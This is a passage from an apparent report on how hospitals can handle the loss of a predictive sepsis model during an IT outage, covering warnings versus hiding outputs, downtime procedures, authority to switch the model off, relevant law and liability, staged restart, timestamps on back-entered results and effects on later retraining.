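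These studies don't show how well a ward would recognise sepsis without its alert. Finding a polyp is a visual search doctors perform many times a day, while a sepsis alert prompts staff to consider a condition they may see much less often. The skills at risk on a ward may also be more basic. For example, nurses who have always had a computer add up the early-warning score may be slow to do it on paper.

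The Polish doctors could see on the screen whether the AI was on, so if they had become less attentive, knowing it was off did not correct that. Hospitals should not assume that a notice that the model is off will immediately return staff to how they worked before it was introduced.

An outage also removes much more than the model. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies kept their equipment, records and telephones. In an attack, a nurse may have to recognise sepsis without past results, a quick way to reach a doctor, or time to think. These losses could easily do more harm than any decline in skill, and could make such a decline harder to compensate for. But an obvious crisis may also make staff more alert. The colonoscopy results are therefore a reason for staff to practise without the model, but they can't be used to predict how many patients an outage would harm.

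### Hiding outputs or showing them with warnings

During downtime, a hospital could hide all of a model's outputs or keep showing them with warnings. Hiding them is simpler and prevents a wrong number from influencing anyone. The wildlife and respiratory-failure studies both give some support for hiding them.

Both experiments favoured hiding, however, because they used predictions that were wrong far more often than a useful model's would be. The wildlife study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Without an abstention message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If w is the share of predictions that are wrong, showing them helps when

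5.1 × (1 − w) > 8.7 × w

which means when w is below about 37%. The exact limit won't apply to sepsis, where a missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. But the decision clearly depends on how often the model is wrong with the inputs it still has.

Hiding everything also discards useful alerts, so the ward's vital-signs mode keeps alerts and hides only low scores. According to the respiratory-failure study, staff may still take a hidden score as good news, so a notice and a task, such as calculating NEWS2, should appear in its place.

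Hiding every output is still better when a model has no tested reduced mode or when someone may have tampered with its inputs. If the outputs were shown with a warning label instead, clinicians would have to correct for an error of unknown size and direction.

When staff can't open the record, they also can't see an on-screen notice. Someone has to tell each ward that the model is off, and a printed sign at the nurses' station would remind the next shift.

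## Downtime procedures and restarting the model

The next shift will see that sign only if someone is assigned to put it up. Hospitals already have procedures for when the health record is unavailable, and the simplest way to prepare for losing a predictive model is to add it to those procedures. The main US guidance on downtime offers little help because it barely covers AI.

### Ordinary downtime procedures

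The US government's health IT office (ONC) publishes the SAFER guides, checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their electronic records. One guide, *Contingency Planning* (2025), recommends that every ward keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours of care, including forms for orders, medicines and tests. The hospital should also have a read-only copy of the record that staff can log in to and print from, ideally refreshed at least hourly. Staff need a way to share news without the hospital's network, such as a mobile phone call tree. The hospital should also run an unannounced drill at least once a year.

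Eight hours of forms would cover many technical faults, but ransomware outages have lasted weeks, so wards also need a way to print or copy more forms without the network. AHA (2026) announced a voluntary programme, run with the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, to prepare for outages of 30 days or longer.

The read-only copy is useful to clinicians, who can see the date on a printout and allow for the age of the data. The sepsis model should stay off, because it would be scoring frozen data.

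The Joint Commission's *Cyber Resilience Readiness Certification Review Process Guide* (2026) lists questions that reviewers may ask on the wards. They cover how staff would send results by landline, radio or runner, who would act as a "downtime coach", and how staff would change the frequency of their rounds when electronic alerts are unavailable. The last question could easily include a sepsis model, but the guide has no question about one. Its only mention of AI is a ban on using it to transcribe the review.

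ONC recommends a written policy on when to declare a downtime, who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides, and how everyone will be told, with a paper copy on every unit. Under the University of Toledo's *Laboratory Downtime Procedure*, for example, the laboratory's IT staff tell users about the downtime and how long it should last, while the laboratory's charge person coordinates the work. If the downtime is unplanned, each hospital floor must tell the laboratory which blood draws it has scheduled.

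The Toledo policy lists error messages, repeated logouts and dead devices as signs of a failure. A nurse might see none of these if only the laboratory feed to the record has stopped. ONC recommends telling users when a connection between systems is not working properly, for example with an alert on the login page. The same alert could also show that the sepsis model is off. But this advice is part of ONC's practice on restarting these connections. ONC rates the evidence for that practice as only "medium", whereas federal rules require most of the guide's other practices.

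Staff do not always follow downtime procedures. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of safety incidents and found 76 linked to downtime. In 35 of these, staff had not followed the procedures or the hospital had none. Staff carried out the procedures successfully in only 21. Almost half of the incidents involved laboratory orders or results. These figures probably exaggerate how often procedures fail, since few people report a downtime that went smoothly. Still, laboratory results seem to be a weak point, and a sepsis model depends on them.

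None of the 13 practices in the contingency guide of ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) concerns AI. AI is covered in a separate guide on organisational responsibilities, so a hospital's downtime planners could easily miss it. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare* (2023) advised hospitals to form a downtime planning committee. Someone who runs the hospital's models should be on that committee.

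Hospitals can write a fallback for a single tool. UVA Health's *Downtime Forms, Plans, Procedures, & Guidelines* lists a form for Glucommander, software that guides doses of intravenous insulin. A sepsis alert could have a similar form, with a NEWS2 chart on one side and the laboratory's telephone number on the other.

### The June 2026 guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced a guide that covers AI failures in much more detail. The guide uses "must" for its baseline requirements, but these bind a hospital only if it adopts them as its own rules.

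The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a dependency assessment for each AI system. Staff estimate the harm from losing the system for 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and 1 week. They also consider whether the work could continue safely without it, how quickly something else could replace it, and whether staff have lost the skill to do the task themselves.

On a 20-bed ward, a one-hour outage of the sepsis model means four missed scores per patient. If nurses calculate NEWS2 on paper every four hours instead, they must complete 120 scores a day, or 840 a week. A ward might manage the first day with its usual staff but need extra nurses by the third. Some attacks have disabled records for four weeks, so hospitals should also assess the effects of an outage that long.

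Every AI system in an important clinical workflow should have a written manual fallback. The Council wants hospitals to test it at least once a year, and more often for high-risk systems. Staff who might use the fallback have to show that they can, and the hospital needs enough people and equipment to run it for as long as it expects the system to be down. A discussion around a table can count as a test, but a drill on the ward would reveal problems that a discussion would not, such as a ward having run out of charts or its only thermometer needing the network.

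The guide also covers cascading failures, in which the loss of one AI system disables others. For example, the failure of an agent that triages patients could disrupt the agents that assign beds and staff. The Council recommends mapping these links and rehearsing the loss of several systems at once. Such rehearsals matter because a ransomware attack can disable many systems together, and their fallbacks may need the same staff. Suppose the fallbacks for a sepsis alert, a falls score and a discharge tool each take four hours of the charge nurse's 12-hour shift. Each fallback would pass a test on its own, but the three together would fill the nurse's whole shift.

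Some of these links run through outside companies. For instance, two tools from different vendors may run on the same cloud service. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a companion guide for finding such hidden dependencies.

The main guide says little about partial feeds. Its dependency assessment covers an AI system that is unavailable, but a sepsis model without laboratory results may still produce scores. The guide's sections on incidents and continuity recommend stopping an AI whose data feed is corrupted, but do not specify how many inputs a model can lose, how old a value can be, or when a reduced mode is acceptable.

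One example of an incident is a sepsis model whose sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60. Staff could not measure such a drop quickly enough during an outage, so they need a trigger they can observe at once, such as a feed that has stopped sending data. Hospitals have to write the rules for these triggers themselves, for example as a series of increasingly limited operating modes.

### Authority to switch the model off

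In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's chart of responsibilities, security and IT staff carry out a shutdown. The chief information security officer is accountable for it if the reason is security, and the chief medical officer if the reason is clinical safety. This division is sensible for a large hospital during office hours, but both officers are probably asleep at 02:46, when the timeout alarm sounds for the invented patient's ward.

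The on-call technician and the senior nurse on duty should each be able to switch the model off without asking permission. They would inform the two officers, who could review the decision in the morning. Switching it back on should require both a technician, to confirm that the data are sound, and a clinician, to confirm that the ward is ready. Staff will sometimes switch off a model that was working, which is acceptable if the ward has a practised fallback but much more harmful if it doesn't.

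The Council also asks for strong protection of the controls that disable an AI system's access, including multi-factor login and approval by more than one person for high-impact actions. These measures make it harder for an intruder to disable a useful alert, but they could also lock out the hospital's own staff if the login service is on the network under attack. A second way to stop the model, such as disconnecting its server by hand, would avoid this. Staff would still need to telephone the wards, because a score may stay on the screen after the server stops.

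Before technicians repair anything, they should save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs. The Council recommends this to preserve evidence. The logs can also show which patients received scores after the feed failed, so that clinicians can check on them. If technicians wipe the server first, the hospital may never learn who those patients were.

### What the law requires

US law requires hospitals to plan for losing data, but it does not specify how a predictive model should behave when that happens. ONC notes that the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, requires a contingency plan. The plan must cover backups, disaster recovery, and how the hospital will keep protecting health information in emergency mode. Hospitals must also test the plan and rank their software by importance, or document why this would be unreasonable and adopt a suitable alternative.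 The rule does not mention models, but a hospital could include its sepsis model in that ranking.

The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that counts as a medical device, which generally includes software that analyses scans. A 2016 law exempts some other decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so a risk score may or may not be a device. Makers of connected devices must have a plan to find and fix security flaws. The agency's non-binding cybersecurity guidance also recommends that devices protect their critical functions even when an attacker has compromised part of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to.

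The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing lost data feeds. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stop it safely, for example with a stop button. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These organisations must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

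As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set them to start on 2 August 2027 for devices that need outside assessment, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For software that triages emergency patients, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the same proposal would move it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A hospital that uses such software should check which date applies to it.

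Even once the articles apply, they will leave a lot to judgement. Article 15 does not define how much missing data a sepsis model must tolerate, and a model could satisfy it either by switching itself off or by entering a reduced mode.

### Who answers for what

The Health Sector Coordinating Council notes that liability for harm involving AI may fall on the hospital, the vendor, the clinician or some combination. The table shows how the council's recommendations apply to an outage.

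| | Before | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Write and test the fallback, and name who can stop the model | Stop the model, tell the wards and provide staff for the fallback | Check the feeds and review patients whose care the model may have affected |
| Vendor | Document the model's inputs and known failures | Report any compromise of the model and help to investigate | Provide evidence that the repaired version works |
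| Clinician | Practise the fallback | Examine the patient, and record any decision that relied on a score | Help to review affected patients |

Suppose the invented patient suffers harm because the model used the old lactate of 1.2 and sent no alert. The vendor might be at fault if it promised that the software would reject old results. The hospital might be at fault if its technicians knew at 02:46 that the feed was down and nobody told the ward. A doctor might also be at fault if they saw a fast heart rate, a fever and rapid breathing but did nothing because there was no alert. The outcome would depend on the contract, local law and the surviving evidence, which is another reason to save the logs.

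Contracts can prevent some disputes, but their deadlines may be too long for clinical use. The Council recommends that vendors notify hospitals of a compromised model or corrupted data without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where the law or the contract requires notice. A model that runs every 15 minutes would calculate 288 scores per patient in that time. For a sepsis alert, a hospital should ask the vendor to telephone within an hour.

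### Restarting step by step

When the record comes back, staff will want the model back, but the connections between systems may not have recovered properly. ONC warns that a badly managed restart can lose or corrupt data in transit without any alert to users, and recommends emptying the queues of waiting messages before stopping or restarting a system. The hospital can then restart the model in six steps.

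| Step | What staff do | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm each feed | Send a known result for a test patient and follow it from the analyser to the model | The value, unit or time changes on the way, or the result never arrives |
| 2. Finish back-entry | Type in the values the model needs for patients still in hospital | Current patients' records still have gaps |
| 3. Check timestamps | Compare a sample of entries with the paper charts | Results show the time of typing instead of the time of the blood draw |
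| 4. Run the model unseen | Calculate live scores but show them only to the testing team | Inputs are missing more often than before the attack |
| 5. Compare scores with the earlier baseline | Rescore saved patients, then compare live scores with those from before the attack | A saved patient's score has changed, or live scores differ for no clear reason |
| 6. Release the model | Have a named clinician approve it, tell the wards and start with one of them | Scores repeatedly contradict what nurses find at the bedside |

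The Health Sector Coordinating Council's conditions for returning a model to use after an incident require staff to find and fix the cause, test the model again, review the care of affected patients, reassess the model's risk and record the lessons. The tests must use both the original benchmarks and data representative of the incident period. Testing on data from that period makes sense if the model malfunctioned while the electronic record was working. After a ransomware attack, however, much of that data may be on paper, so the hospital might have to finish weeks of back-entry before it could run the test. It would be more practical to test the model first on data like what it is about to receive.

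Entering paper records after downtime can take a long time. If nurses on a 20-bed ward record the seven parts of NEWS2 every four hours, they produce 840 values a day, or 23,520 in four weeks. Typing them all at five seconds each would take almost 33 hours. If the model uses only the past 48 hours of data, staff need to enter 1,680 values to restart it, which would take a little over two hours. They could then enter diagnoses, allergies and medicines for every patient, and scan the remaining charts.

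ONC also recommends temporary record numbers for patients who arrive during downtime. Staff must match these to permanent records before they enter any results. Otherwise one patient might have two incomplete records, and the model would score each separately.

### Late alerts from old results

Suppose the patient's lactate of 4.0 was measured at 08:00 on Monday. The patient received antibiotics that morning and recovered, and by 09:00 on Thursday had a lactate of 1.1 and a normal heart rate. The record comes back online at noon on Thursday. At 14:00 a clerk types in Monday's result.

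If the software uses the time of entry, it will treat 4.0 as the patient's current lactate. In the toy model, the log-odds are then −4 + 0.8 × 4.0 = −0.8, a risk of 31%. The software therefore sends an alert for an illness that doctors treated three days earlier. With Thursday's result, the risk would be about 4%. If staff across the hospital are typing in old results, clinicians could miss a genuine alert among the late ones.

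The software should therefore use the time of the blood draw. Monday's result would then be 78 hours old, past a four-hour expiry limit, and could not trigger an alert. In its questions for radiology departments, the Joint Commission asks how staff will enter backlogged data "with appropriate timestamps", but does not specify which time is appropriate.

The best order of entry also depends on which timestamp the software uses. If it uses the time of the blood draw, staff should enter the newest results first, because those describe the patient's current condition. If it can use only the time of entry, staff should work from oldest to newest so that the latest result comes last. Even then, every result will appear recent, so the alert should stay off until staff have finished.

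Someone still needs to look at old results that are blocked from the alert, because back-entry might uncover a dangerous one that never reached a doctor. A clerk should pass any such result to a clinician, who can check whether anyone acted on it.

### How long to run the model unseen

A hospital can test the restored software before running it on live data. It could keep the inputs and scores of 200 past patients on an offline disk and have the restored model score them again. The scores should be identical. A difference might mean that technicians had restored an older version of the model or an outdated table of units. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends checking the model's digital signature, but that would not detect a fault in the software that prepares the inputs.

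Live scores are harder to interpret, because a change in the patients could raise the average even if every feed is sound. A repair can also change the scores. Fixing the troponin input shifted the scores of the Mayo Clinic's palliative care model, according to the error log that Faust and colleagues published. A change in scores at restart may therefore show that a repair has worked.

The same team found that the model's average predicted risk rose slightly but steadily over two years. The weeks just before the attack are therefore a better baseline than the original training data, provided the intruders were not already altering records.

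A short run with alerts hidden from staff will reveal only large faults. If the model normally sends ten alerts a day, the hospital would expect 30 in three days, but chance alone could produce anything from about 20 to 41. A fault that halved the number of alerts would probably show up, while one that removed a fifth of them would usually go unnoticed. The hospital would need about 18 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop.

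Waiting 18 days also leaves staff without a tool that may help them. If the feeds, timestamps and saved patients have all passed their tests, a hospital could reasonably release the model on one ward after a few days and keep counting alerts. Nurses there should continue to calculate NEWS2 until the count is large enough to be informative. If the model failed any of those tests, running it unseen for longer would not make up for the failure.

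### The outage in the training data

Months later, developers may use the hospital's records to retrain the model, and the outage can mislead them. A back-entered result has two important times. Let c be the time of the blood draw and e the time when the result reached the record. For a prediction at time t, the software could have used the result only if

e ≤ t

and the age of the result was t − c. For Monday's lactate, c is 08:00 on Monday and e is 14:00 on Thursday. If the training data keep only c, the result will look as if the model had it on Monday morning.

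If the data keep only the original time of a lab result entered after an outage, this may do little harm when developers are training a model for ordinary days, when the result would have arrived promptly. But it would make a test of the model's performance during the outage look far too good, because the test would include results that had not yet been entered. If the data keep only the time of entry, a high lactate appears after the antibiotics, when the patient was already better, and a model could learn that high lactate goes with recovery. Hospitals should keep both times and mark the value as typed from paper.

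If staff enter detailed results after an outage only for patients still in hospital, those who died during the outage will have nearly empty records. A model trained on these records to predict death could learn to associate missing results with a higher risk of death, when they usually indicate a lower one.

Outcomes can go missing too. Suppose 5% of patients normally have a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, but staff never enter 40% of the diagnoses from a four-week outage. The recorded rate for those weeks falls to 3%. The average over a full year that includes the outage falls only to 4.8%, but the average over the latest 13 weeks, also including the outage, falls to 4.4%. A model retrained on those 13 weeks would tend to underestimate the risk of sepsis.

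Excluding the outage is therefore a sensible default, and it removes only about 8% of a year's data. The excluded period has to be slightly longer than the outage. If the model uses the previous 48 hours of data to predict the next 24, developers should leave out every prediction from 24 hours before the outage began to 48 hours after it ended. Inputs that cover a longer period, such as diagnoses from the past year, will still have a gap, so staff should enter those first.

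Developers should mark the outage data instead of deleting them, because they are rare evidence of how patients and staff do without a working record. The hospital could use these data to test its next reduced mode, for example by checking whether a vital-signs model would have flagged the patients who deteriorated.

An outage alone is not a reason to retrain the model. Faust and colleagues advise teams to fix errors in the data before considering retraining, because many problems need only a small repair to the data supply. If the model is a medical device, retraining may also require the vendor to get a new FDA review, unless the change falls within a plan the agency has already authorised. If the model worked before the attack and its data feeds and patient population have returned to normal, it can usually go back into service unchanged.
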